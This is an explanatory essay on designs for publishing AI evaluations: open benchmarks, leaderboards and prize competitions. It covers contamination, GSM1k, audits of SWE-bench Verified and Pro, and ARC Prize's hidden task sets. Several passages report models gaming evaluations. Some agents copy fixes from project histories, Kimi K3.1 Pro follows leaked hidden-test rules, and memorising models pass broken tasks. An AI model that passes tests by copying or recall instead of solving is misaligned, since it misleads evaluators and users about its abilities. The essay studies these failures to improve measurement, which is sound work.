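# Designs for publishing AI evaluations: open benchmarks, leaderboards and prize competitions

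## What is published when an AI evaluation is published

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do. A benchmark is an evaluation in a fixed form that others can reuse, with the same questions and the same marking each time. Its scores let a reader compare two systems, or this year's systems with last year's. Developers quote the scores when they release a model, and executives quote them to investors. In his essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt gives the example of MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions whose scores now appear in presentations to shareholders.

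A benchmark's maintainer has to decide how much of it to publish. They can post every question with its answer and leave the testing to others, keep a public ranking, or hold a contest with hidden questions, a compute limit and prize money. The maintainer could use the same questions in any of these designs, but the scores would mean different things.

### The parts of an evaluation

GSM8K is a benchmark of grade-school mathematics word problems. Each problem is an *item*, the general term for one task or question in a benchmark, and each has a short answer. The *grader* decides whether the system solved the item, and can be a program, an answer key, a person or another model. GSM8K uses exact matching, so a response counts only if it equals the stored answer.

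The *harness* is the software around the model during the test: the prompts, tools, memory and limits. Every test of a language model needs one, even if it is only a few lines of code that insert the question and extract the answer from the reply. The rules cover how many attempts the system gets, how much computing it may use, whether it may search the web and who may enter. The reported score is usually the share of items solved. A score is *self-reported* if the entrant states it and *verified* if the maintainer or another independent party obtained or reproduced it.

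Grading methods vary in how much judgement they involve. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the scoring, 17.1% used a language model as judge and 13.0% used human raters. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers usually can't tell how much of a two-point lead is due to chance.

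People use all these words in different ways. In its January 2026 notice *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology said that consistent evaluation practices were only beginning to emerge, and asked the public which terms the field should standardise.

### Three ways to publish

An *open benchmark* is a benchmark whose items and grader are public, so anyone can run it and report a score. A *leaderboard* is a maintained public ranking of systems on one or more benchmarks. A *prize competition* is a contest with a deadline, fixed rules and prize money, in which the organiser usually scores entries on hidden items. The table gives the typical arrangement for each.

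| | Open benchmark | Leaderboard | Prize competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the items | Everyone | Everyone, or only the maintainer and the model providers that receive them during a test | Entrants see practice items; the organiser keeps the final items |
| Who sees the answers | Everyone | Often only the maintainer | Only the organiser, at least until the deadline |
| Who has the grader | Everyone | The maintainer, and sometimes everyone | The organiser; entrants usually know the metric |
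| Who chooses the harness | Each tester | The maintainer, or the entrant under the maintainer's conditions | The entrant, within the organiser's limits |
| Who sets the rules | The authors recommend, but cannot enforce | The maintainer, as conditions for a listing | The organiser, in advance |
| Who runs the test | Anyone | The maintainer or the entrant | The organiser |
| What comes out | A self-reported score | A place in a ranking that can change at any time | A final placing and a prize |

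Real benchmarks mix these designs. A leaderboard can rank systems on an open benchmark, and a competition can show a running leaderboard until its deadline. Maintainers also keep test items secret to different degrees. They release a *public set* to everyone. They withhold a *semi-private set* from the public but send its items to outside model providers during testing, because a commercial model that runs on its owner's computers must receive the questions there. They run a *private set* only on trusted or offline machines. Keeping items secret guards against *contamination*, which happens when test items or their answers reach a system before or during the test.

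ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzles for AI systems, combines tasks with three levels of access. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version as having 400 public training tasks, 120 semi-private tasks and 120 private ones. Anyone can practise on the public tasks. During a competition, the running leaderboard shows scores on the semi-private tasks, and the final result depends on the private tasks.

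Each task in the series is an item in the sense above. François Chollet published the first version, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, usually about three. The same unstated rule, such as filling each closed shape with yellow, turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, producing the whole output, with two attempts. Grids go up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and each task follows a different logic, so memorised solutions should be of no use. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps this format but needs longer reasoning, with rules that take several steps or give symbols a meaning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the third version, reports that people spend about 300 seconds on an ARC-AGI-2 task, against about 30 seconds on an ARC-AGI-1 task. ARC-AGI-3 drops the worked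 examples and puts the test-taker in a turn-based game on a 64-by-64 grid, with a handful of keys and sometimes a click. The test-taker gets no instructions or stated goal, so it has to try actions to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people.

### Where the designs came from

Around 1960, laboratories working on machine reading of handwriting each tested their own methods on their own data. Two Bell Labs researchers, Highleyman and Kamentsky, had fifty people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, and put the resulting 1,800 characters on punch cards. Highleyman later offered copies to anyone who would pay for reproduction and postage. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) reports that a rival method, whose inventors had recorded 78.4% accuracy, scored 19.6% on the new characters. Highleyman thought the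 dataset was too incomplete to be a proper standard, but laboratories adopted it because it was available.

The *common task method*, which grew out of distrust of researchers, added an independent evaluator. In 1969 John Pierce, a vice president at Bell Labs, had complained that people in speech recognition behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers", and from 1975 to 1986 the US government funded no research on speech recognition or machine translation. According to the linguist Mark Liberman, funding resumed because Charles Wayne, a programme manager at the defence research agency DARPA, found a way to protect funders from salesmanship. Every team got the same training data and worked on the same precisely defined task. NIST, a neutral party, kept the test data secret, scored the systems and reported the results.

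Researchers at first disliked being tested twice a year, and one complained that it was like being back in first grade. But they were soon testing themselves every hour on data they had set aside for the purpose, and some laboratories joined without any funding. This change of habit matters as much as the official scores. Researchers now had a score that they trusted, could get often and with little effort, and could work to improve.

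*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) recounts how the method spread to information extraction, text retrieval and machine translation, and gives Fred Jelinek of IBM much of the credit for the idea. NIST still works in much the same way. In July 2026 it started an evaluation programme in which developers volunteer models for testing on data the developers do not see, which NIST (2026) presents as a protection against contamination.

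ImageNet brought the common task to computer vision. In its yearly challenge, from 2010 to 2017, every group trained on the same set of about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, and the organisers scored everyone on one held-out test set. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the system's five guesses. The 2012 winner, AlexNet, was the only deep-learning entry. Its error rate of 16.4% was about ten percentage points below the runner-up's, and by 2014 nearly all entrants had switched to deep learning, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019). By 2017 the winning error was 2.25%, against roughly 5% for a trained human, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports, and the organisers retired the classification contest. The benchmark had reached *saturation*, meaning that leading systems scored so near the maximum that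 the test no longer separated them.

Much of machine learning, meanwhile, kept the common data but stopped using a referee. Hardt writes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that statistical theory called for keeping the test set locked away, but researchers put theirs on the internet for everybody to use. These open benchmarks are cheap to run but impossible to police.

Industry competitions also used a referee to score entries, and added prize money. In 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million to anyone who could make its film recommendations 10% more accurate. It released 100 million customer ratings, held back a private test set and showed the standings on a public leaderboard. A team led by AT&T researchers won in 2009. Their system met the accuracy target, but Netflix never put it into service. It combined 104 algorithms, and the company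 judged that the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work. Orr and Kang add that Netflix had by then also moved into streaming and cared more about what people watched than about how many stars they gave it.

Kaggle turned this kind of contest into an ongoing business. A sponsor provides data, a metric and a deadline, and entrants compete for medals, reputation and often cash. *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025) dates Kaggle's founding to 2010, though *Academic competitions* (2023) gives 2009. Google bought the company in 2017. The first formal ARC-AGI competition ran on Kaggle in 2020.

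### What pressure does to a score

All of these designs give people a reason to raise a score. *Optimisation pressure* is the strength of the selection for a high score. A developer applies a little of it by building two versions of a model and keeping the better scorer, and a great deal by keeping the best of ten thousand.

The standard warning about such pressure is *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. He noticed in 1975 that monetary measures stopped tracking inflation once central banks adopted them as targets, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recounts. Most people know the law in Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In AI, the link between score and ability can weaken in several ways. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) mentions training on public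 data that includes the test items, selective reporting, and tuning a model to its raters' preferences.

Strathern's sentence is too strong if taken literally, because how much damage the pressure does depends on the errors in the measure. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) formalises this relation. Let M be the measured score, G the true goal and ξ the discrepancy between them. Rising pressure is modelled by keeping only the fraction α of candidate systems with the highest M and letting α shrink towards zero. The effect depends on how common extreme values of ξ are compared with extreme values of G. If extreme errors are rare enough, a very high score still tends to come from a very good system. As they become more common, the correlation between M and G among the remaining candidates falls towards zero, and stricter selection gains nothing. If they are more common still, the correlation turns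 negative, and raising the cut-off on M lowers the average G of the remaining candidates. ImageNet seems to have avoided these problems for a long time. Hardt observes that it supported real improvements for nearly a decade under fierce competition.

A benchmark can also fail to measure the intended ability before anyone competes on it. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score measures the ability that its authors say it measures. The term comes from psychological testing, where testers cannot observe a trait such as personality directly and have to argue that their questionnaire measures it. Benchmark authors face the same problem with "reasoning". In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of their benchmark's construct validity.

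One of their examples is AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator, so the people who write it choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high AIME score would not predict how a model copes with larger numbers, which Bean and colleagues note language models struggle with. A developer who presents the score as proof that a model is good at mathematics is therefore claiming more than the test shows, which is a failure of construct validity even if nobody gamed the test.

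Suppose a developer trains fifty variants of the model and releases the one with the highest AIME score. This selection doesn't favour careful work with awkward numbers, and a variant that has learned to expect tidy ones may well score highest. The score rises while the untested part of mathematical ability stays the same or gets worse. If the developer then keeps adjusting the model after each result on the same exam, some of the later gains will disappear on fresh questions, which is called *adaptive overfitting*.

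How much the developer does this depends partly on the maintainer, who decides whether the answers are public, how often an entrant may submit, whose harness runs the model and what first place is worth. Each of these choices affects what entrants do, and therefore what the score means.

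## Releasing the tasks and the answers

OpenAI released GSM8K in 2021 as a download of about 8,500 word problems with worked solutions, including 1,319 in the test set. To get a score, a team runs its model through a harness, often the free LM Evaluation Harness from the research group EleutherAI, which shows the model five solved problems from the training portion and then a test question. The harness takes the last number in the reply as the model's answer. The team can then publish the percentage of correct answers without telling OpenAI.

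A team using this harness still has to choose settings such as the reply limit and the prompt. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) ran many models through it for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. The default limit of 256 tokens (word fragments) per reply cut some models off in the middle of their reasoning, so they raised it to 1,000. They also gave every model the same prompt, and warned that their figures could be lower than those of developers who had picked the prompt that best suited their own model.

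### What outsiders can do with it

Anyone who doubts a published score can repeat the test for the price of running the model. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, did this with SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how CAIS staff first reproduced OpenAI's reported scores for GPT-5.4 to check that their own set-up worked. They also found faults in the testing software and contributed the fixes. *SWE-bench Verified*, from the research institute Epoch AI, gives scores on a related benchmark. Epoch AI uses the same simple harness for most models, so readers can compare developers without relying on each one's own set-up.

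Other researchers can build on released tasks. *RealSWE*, for example, took tasks from both of these coding benchmarks to study how coding agents cope when a request reads like something a real user would write. This required no work from the original maintainers. Closed tests exclude outside researchers. MedHELM, a medical leaderboard run from Stanford, draws on 35 benchmarks, 14 of them private. Sayed and Schuldt (2025) point out in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* that smaller laboratories may struggle to get fair recognition on a leaderboard that does not take public submissions.

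Outsiders can also read the items and find the mistakes in them, which turned out to matter a great deal for SWE-bench.

### Test items in the training data

Developers train language models on text from the web, which includes open benchmarks. Copies of a benchmark spread as people quote its questions, upload its files again and build new datasets from them, so a developer can train on the test without meaning to.

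Pre-training, the first stage of training, produces a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tests base models for leaked questions by giving each one a few solved examples and one test question, then letting it keep writing after it has answered. A base model normally makes up more questions in the same style. Some of the models instead wrote out the next real questions in the test set, in order and with the right answers, although none of these had been in the prompt. One reproduced the misspelling "examble" from a programming problem. An item counted as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question, any answer options and the reference answer, with no differences except in capital letters and spacing.

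The table shows results for four base models from Chinese companies. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems. The averages cover 20 benchmarks.

| Base model | HumanEval items leaked | GSM8K items leaked | Average score | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
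| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last. The last column doesn't measure the models' true ability, because a model may be able to solve an item that it has also memorised. ERNIE's GSM8K score falls from 91.21 to 17.21 under this rule, but it can almost certainly solve more than 17% of grade-school problems unaided. The method can also miss leaked items, because a model may have learned an item well enough to answer it but not recite it word for word. A low leak count therefore doesn't show that a model hasn't learned the test items.

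How much a leak adds to a score depends on the model and the test items. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) tested an extreme case by training GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on public test sets. The model then scored well on parts of HELM Lite, a Stanford leaderboard, without any general improvement. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites a more ordinary case, a 2024 study of two programming benchmarks by Riddell, Ni and Cohan. Models did much better on the items that most resembled their pre-training data than on those that resembled it least, with gaps of 32 to 62.5%. Leakage may not explain all of that gap, since the problems that appear most often on the web may also be easier.

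Post-training, the later stages of training, can also leak a benchmark. Terminal-Bench gives an agent (a model that works in steps and uses tools) a job to do on a computer's command line, and hidden tests check the result. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated an experiment by Schaeffer and Räuker, who had found that the model Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned rules that were in the hidden tests but not in its instructions. In the repeat, it did so on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. When asked to list its instructions for a task that requires a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, the model gave the exact vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, though harmony textbooks also give vocal ranges, which weakens this example. The difference between the two versions is stronger evidence, even though another model did the counting and each task had only one attempt.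 Schaeffer and Räuker had also edited a task so that it contradicted a hidden rule, and Kimi K3.1 Pro still followed the hidden rule.

### What canary strings and overlap checks miss

A *canary string* is a long random code that the maintainer puts in every file of a benchmark. Developers can search their training data for the code and remove any document that contains it. If a finished model can reproduce the code, it has probably trained on at least one of the files. But a canary only works if developers look for it and copies of the benchmark keep it. Someone who pastes a question into a forum or translates it will usually leave out the code.

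Developers can also run an *overlap check*, which searches for the items themselves. The simplest version looks for long runs of identical words. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a more thorough check, which compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items and looked for exact matches, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. It left out the reference answers and the private scoring criteria. Such a check can find a copied question, but not a document that gives away an answer without the question.

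Simple text matching misses paraphrases and datasets derived from a benchmark, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes in its review of the problem. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) deliberately created such a leak by training a model on reworded versions of 660 GSM8K test questions, half of the test, with every number and answer unchanged.

Few developers publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't run an overlap check and have to look for signs in the model's behaviour. A model may assign suspiciously high probability to the test questions, or complete a question after seeing its first half. Neither proves that the model was trained on the questions, because some sentences are easy to predict anyway. A more direct method is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether the score falls.

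### GSM1k

In 2024 Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing to AI developers, created GSM1k, a new set of problems modelled on GSM8K. Its annotators wrote each problem to resemble three GSM8K problems of a given difficulty, without help from a language model. Other annotators then solved the problem without seeing the answer, and Scale dropped it if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. Scale kept 1,205 of these, chosen so that their answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, because models do worse with large numbers. It kept the set private at first.

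The comparison only works if GSM8K and GSM1k are equally hard, so Zhang and colleagues tested this. They showed people four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k and paid them to find the odd one out. People chose correctly 21.83% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. Two models whose training data predated GSM8K scored about the same on both sets.

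The largest drops on the new GSM1k problems were about 8 percentage points. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them. The leading models of the time, from the Gemini, GPT and Claude families, showed little or no drop, and some Claude models did slightly better. Even the models that dropped had learned some arithmetic, since Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

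The leading models may have avoided a drop in score because their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or because the models were good enough to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

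They also checked whether memorisation explained the drops. If it did, the models that best predicted the text of GSM8K's test questions should have had the largest drops. The relationship was modest (a Spearman correlation of 0.36) and had clear exceptions. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest drops but did not predict the questions especially well. The Llemma models predicted them well and had a few GSM8K problems in their training data, but their scores hardly dropped.

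Two later papers are cautious about the result. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that GSM1k could be harder than GSM8K in some way that the matching missed, or that models could have adapted to GSM8K's style without memorising its problems. Human solving times are evidence against a general difference in difficulty, but people and models may not find the same things hard. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that the experiment cannot rule out every explanation other than contamination, or guarantee that no model had seen GSM1k.

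*VeRA* (2026) ran a similar test on newer models and harder problems, using variants from an automated pipeline instead of human-written problems. Across 16 models, average accuracy on AIME 2024, the mathematics exam from the last section, fell by 14.2 points on the fresh variants (95% confidence interval 11.4 to 17.0), and every model did worse. Unlike GSM1k, the test controlled for the way the new problems were made, by using the same pipeline to produce variants of Beyond-AIME, a set of similar difficulty that far fewer people use. Relative to that control, the drop on AIME 2024 was still 13.2 points. *GSM-SEM* (2026) found a similar pattern. Its 14 models consistently did worse on reworked GSM problems, but models showed no drop on reworked items from a benchmark released only in November 2025.

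GSM1k is weak evidence that leading models don't benefit from having seen a test's questions, because a model that can already do grade-school arithmetic has little to gain from seeing them. It has more to gain on a hard exam, which may be why even the strongest models' scores dropped in the newer test.

### Training on the test task

The Math-Shepherd result suggests that a model can fit a benchmark closely without having seen its items. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some developers collected training data similar to GSM8K, or chose between versions of a model by their GSM8K scores. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls the wider practice *training on the test task*, meaning any use of knowledge about the evaluation during training. For example, a developer who expects buyers to look at MMLU can train on thousands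 of other multiple-choice exam questions. An overlap check would not detect this, because the training data contains no test items.

They don't regard this as cheating, just as a student who practises on old exam papers breaks no rule. Training on the task also produces a better model for customers who want that task done. But it makes comparisons with models that haven't had the same training unfair, so they propose training every model briefly on the same task data before the test.

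Before the adjustment, newer models seemed to score higher on MMLU than older models given the same amount of pre-training computation. After it, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that old and new models followed the same curve. Accuracy also began to rise at a much smaller model size, so the apparently sudden arrival of the ability in large models was partly due to preparation for the test. A reader who took the raw scores as evidence of better pre-training methods would have been wrong, even though nobody had leaked anything.

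Making small changes to familiar tasks can show how narrowly a model was prepared for them. MaxxBench alters the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, with new tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the altered ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the altered tasks may simply be harder, but the lower score is still the safer estimate for someone planning to use either model on slightly unusual code.

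### Answers found during the test

An agent with internet access can look up answers that its developer kept out of the training data. Han, Mankikar and colleagues named this problem in the title of their 2025 paper, "Search-time data contamination". Using test items published after the model's training ended gives less protection when the agent can still find them online.

Coding benchmarks are especially prone to leaked answers, because many take their items from real software projects, whose public records include the solution. The analysis firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because it found some models copying solutions from the projects' change histories instead of solving the tasks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. A tester can prevent such copying by deleting the history and cutting off the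 network, but can't cut off the network if the benchmark tests how well an agent searches the web.

### SWE-bench and its successors

SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses problems that programmers had reported and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The system gets the original report and the code from before the fix, and has to write a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. The grader then runs two groups of tests. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, and the second checks that everything else still works. The patch has to pass every test, and the system can't see the tests while writing it.

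Programmers had written these tests to check one particular fix, though other fixes were often correct too. In August 2024 OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* argued that SWE-bench underestimated models because some tasks were hard or impossible to solve. At the time, the best agents scored 20% on the full set. OpenAI had worked with SWE-bench's creators on a cleaner version. *RealSWE* (2026) recounts that 93 professional developers reviewed 1,699 tasks and threw out those with vague descriptions or unsuitable tests, which left 500. Scores on this subset, SWE-bench Verified, became the standard measure of coding ability in model launches.

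OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified eighteen months later. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were the reason. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved reliably in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description did not mention, and in 18.8% they checked for extra features. One task asks for a fix to a program that draws diagrams of code. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never gives, so a correct patch that uses another name will fail.

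The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited. OpenAI had picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, where faults were most likely. The audit found about 82 bad tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and did not examine the other 362. Still, if nobody could pass those 82 by honest work, the highest possible score was about 84%, and the leading system had already reached 80.9%.

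Some models passed tasks that should have been nearly impossible, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31 of them. One of these tasks, from the Django project, had tests that required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from Django's release notes. Faulty tests and contamination made each other worse, because a model that had memorized the original fix could supply required details that could not be worked out from the description.

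OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about each task, for up to 15 turns, to see what they remembered. GPT-5 could see the answers while it asked the questions, but a second model checked that it had not revealed too much. GPT-5.2 reproduced the original fix to one task from a fragment of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited the details of a fix when given only the task's ID. These examples show that all three models had seen some of the material in training. OpenAI did not say for how many of the 500 tasks this was true, so readers cannot tell from its report how much memorization had raised the scores.

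A canary string could not have prevented this contamination, because the fixes were on GitHub before the benchmark existed. For future benchmarks, OpenAI recommended password-protected files and strict filtering by canary string. In the meantime, it told developers to use SWE-Bench Pro.

In *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), Scale AI presented the benchmark as resistant to contamination, with longer tasks and code that models had not yet seen. Its 1,865 tasks come from 41 projects and are divided into a public set, a held-out set and a commercial set of code owned by start-ups. At launch in September 2025, GPT-5 scored 23.3% on the public set, while most leading models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's probe found fewer and milder signs of memorisation in Pro than in Verified, and no model could recite a complete fix for a Pro task.

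The day after OpenAI's announcement, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, urged developers not to switch to the benchmark. Its author had audited 100 random tasks with Claude's help. Many of the tests barely checked the feature in question, and one task's tests required a wrong answer because Scale had copied them before the project's programmers corrected a mistake. A commenter who had audited the whole public set judged 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, and had reported this to the maintainers but got no reply.

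In July 2026 OpenAI reached much the same conclusion. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then examined these, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken (27.4% of all 731). Five engineers also reviewed each of the 286 and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and retracts OpenAI's recommendation from five months earlier.

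By then the best score on the public set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means passing about 587 of the 731 tasks. The agents counted only 531 sound tasks, so the system must have passed at least 56 broken ones, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Some of these had tests so weak that an incomplete patch would pass, but weak tests were the main fault in only about 30 tasks by the agents' count and 69 by the engineers'. That leaves some 26 to 36 passes on tasks whose tests or instructions should have made even a correct solution fail. It is unclear from OpenAI's figures whether the system guessed or remembered what the tests required, or whether the auditors were too strict.

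### Were the public answers worth it?

Outsiders could find these faults only because Scale had published the tests and the original fixes. *TestJack*, an independent audit of coding benchmarks from October 2026, used Pro's public set because it was the only part with available reference patches. The held-out and commercial sets may be just as faulty. At launch, models scored lower on the commercial set than on the public one (17.8% against 22.7% for Claude Opus 4.1, according to Scale Labs), but harder code, faulty tests or less contamination could each explain the difference.

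Publishing the answers also made them available for any developer to train on and any agent with a browser to look up. In principle, a maintainer could avoid this by showing the answers only to chosen auditors, but would be very unlikely to have chosen an anonymous forum user who thought the benchmark was bad. Publishing the answers also doesn't guarantee that anyone will check them or that the maintainer will listen. Verified was the industry's standard for a year and a half before OpenAI published its audit, and the person who checked all of Pro was ignored. The case for releasing the answers is strong when a benchmark is built from code that is already public, because hiding them gains little. It is weaker for newly written items, because their answers are secret until the maintainer releases them.

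OpenAI helped to make Verified and competes on it, and it later announced that the scores no longer meant much. Its first audit started from tasks that its own model had failed, an approach that finds tests that are too strict but overlooks those that are too lenient. As Ganhotra complains, OpenAI published its conclusions about Pro without saying which tasks were broken, so its rivals cannot recalculate their scores on the sound ones. However, OpenAI named its own GPT-5.2 among the contaminated models, and its second audit made its earlier advice look careless. Independent figures also support OpenAI, whose two counts, excluding tasks with weak tests, come to 23% and 25%, close to the top of the commenter's range of 15 to 24%.

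When OpenAI stops reporting scores on a benchmark, others can keep using it. In October 2026 *TestJack* still called Verified the de facto standard for coding agents. A month later the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gave scores on Verified, on the original 731 tasks of Pro, and on 51 hard tasks chosen from a revised version of Pro after Scale had removed the ambiguous tasks.

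## Keeping tasks back or replacing them

A developer can't train on test questions that have never left the maintainer's computers. ARC Prize, the non-profit foundation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, has therefore scored selected models on a hidden test set from the start. It wants a high score to mean that a model can handle new puzzles, not that it was trained on the public ones. But ARC Prize can't test a commercial model without sending the questions to the company that runs it.

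### Who sees which tasks

Under ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy*, the semi-private tasks go to companies such as OpenAI and Google through an API, which lets outside software send questions to a model and receive replies. ARC Prize uses these tasks for its Verified Leaderboard, which ranks commercial models. Only a very small number of trusted parties receive the private tasks, which Chollet and colleagues describe as "theoretically free from leakage". ARC Prize reports top scores only on the semi-private and private sets.

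The newest version, *ARC-AGI-3*, has 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 private. ARC Prize publishes a result for each public game but only a total for the others, so a developer doesn't learn which hidden games its model failed.

Every test on the semi-private set sends copies of the tasks to an outside provider's servers. The provider may log the request to bill for it, investigate a fault or look for misuse, and the log can later end up in a training set by accident. The number of copies grows with the leaderboard. Between June 9 and November 20, 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* page gained 38 entries from 14 developers. If even one of those developers carelessly trained on its logs, the set would no longer be a reliable test of its models.

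Leaked questions are also more useful in this benchmark than in most, even without the answers, which the provider never receives. ARC-AGI tasks are meant to be easy for people, and at least two members of the public solved each ARC-AGI-2 task in testing, so anyone who found the tasks in a log could write out the solutions in an afternoon or two. A leaked research problem in mathematics would be much less useful without its solution.

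ARC Prize mainly protects its hidden tasks by requiring every provider it tests to accept a *zero-data-retention agreement*, a promise not to keep the prompts or the model's replies after answering them. It also turns off web search, because a model that searched for help could put a hidden task on the open web. ARC Prize cannot inspect providers' systems to check that they keep the promise, and even a provider that deletes everything learns a little from each score it receives. ARC Prize acknowledges that some leakage is possible over time, so it calls the task set semi-private and plans to release a new version of the benchmark roughly every year.

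### Claude Fable 5 and the 30-day rule

In June 2026 ARC Prize could not get this promise from Anthropic for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9 as the most capable model it had made generally available. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic would keep all prompts and outputs from models of this class for 30 days, on every platform, to support its safety work. This ruled out zero data retention for these models, though eligible customers could still have it with older Claude models. Anthropic could also keep data for longer if it was part of a safety investigation or if the law required it.

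ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests because it would not expose its hidden tasks to the retention rule, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch. The foundation said it would post the results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. Some other evaluators withheld their unpublished questions for the same reason.

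Anthropic gave safety, not training, as its purpose for storing the data, so the danger was indirect. But a company that competes on the benchmark would have stored a complete copy of the semi-private tasks for a month or more, under terms that allowed for review of the stored data. ARC Prize could have accepted the risk for one model, but it would then have had trouble refusing the next company that asked for the same arrangement.

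Three days after the release, the US government forced Anthropic to make the model unavailable over a jailbreak (a way round its safeguards), as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, so for a while the retention terms hardly mattered. Anthropic dropped the retention requirement when it launched Fable 5.1, less than three months after imposing it. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* attributes the reversal to pressure from business customers. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a system for monitoring safety without storing customers' prompts and outputs, so Anthropic's customers could point to a rival that offered what they wanted. A small foundation's refusal to publish a score probably had much less influence.

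ARC Prize now lists Fable 5 with 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, but no score on ARC-AGI-3. The entry gives the model's release date but not the date or terms of the test. Anthropic may have made an exception for ARC Prize, or ARC Prize may have waited until the rule no longer applied. Fable 5.2, released in November, has scores on all three versions, including 97.72% on ARC-AGI-3.

Because of the delay, readers had no verified ARC-AGI score for a leading model in the days when they were deciding what to make of it. An open benchmark would not have had this problem, since it has no private tasks to protect.

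### The gap between public and hidden scores

ARC Prize also checks for leaked tasks by comparing models' scores on public and hidden tasks of the same difficulty. Developers can practise on the public tasks, so models should score higher on those. If the difference shrinks over the years, the hidden tasks may have leaked, and models may be benefiting from practice on both sets.

The reasoning is easier to check when the difference is split into its causes. Let *d* be the number of points by which the public set is easier for a given model, *p* the points that the model gains from exposure to the public tasks, and *h* the points that it gains from exposure to the hidden ones. Then

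public score − hidden score = *d* + *p* − *h*.

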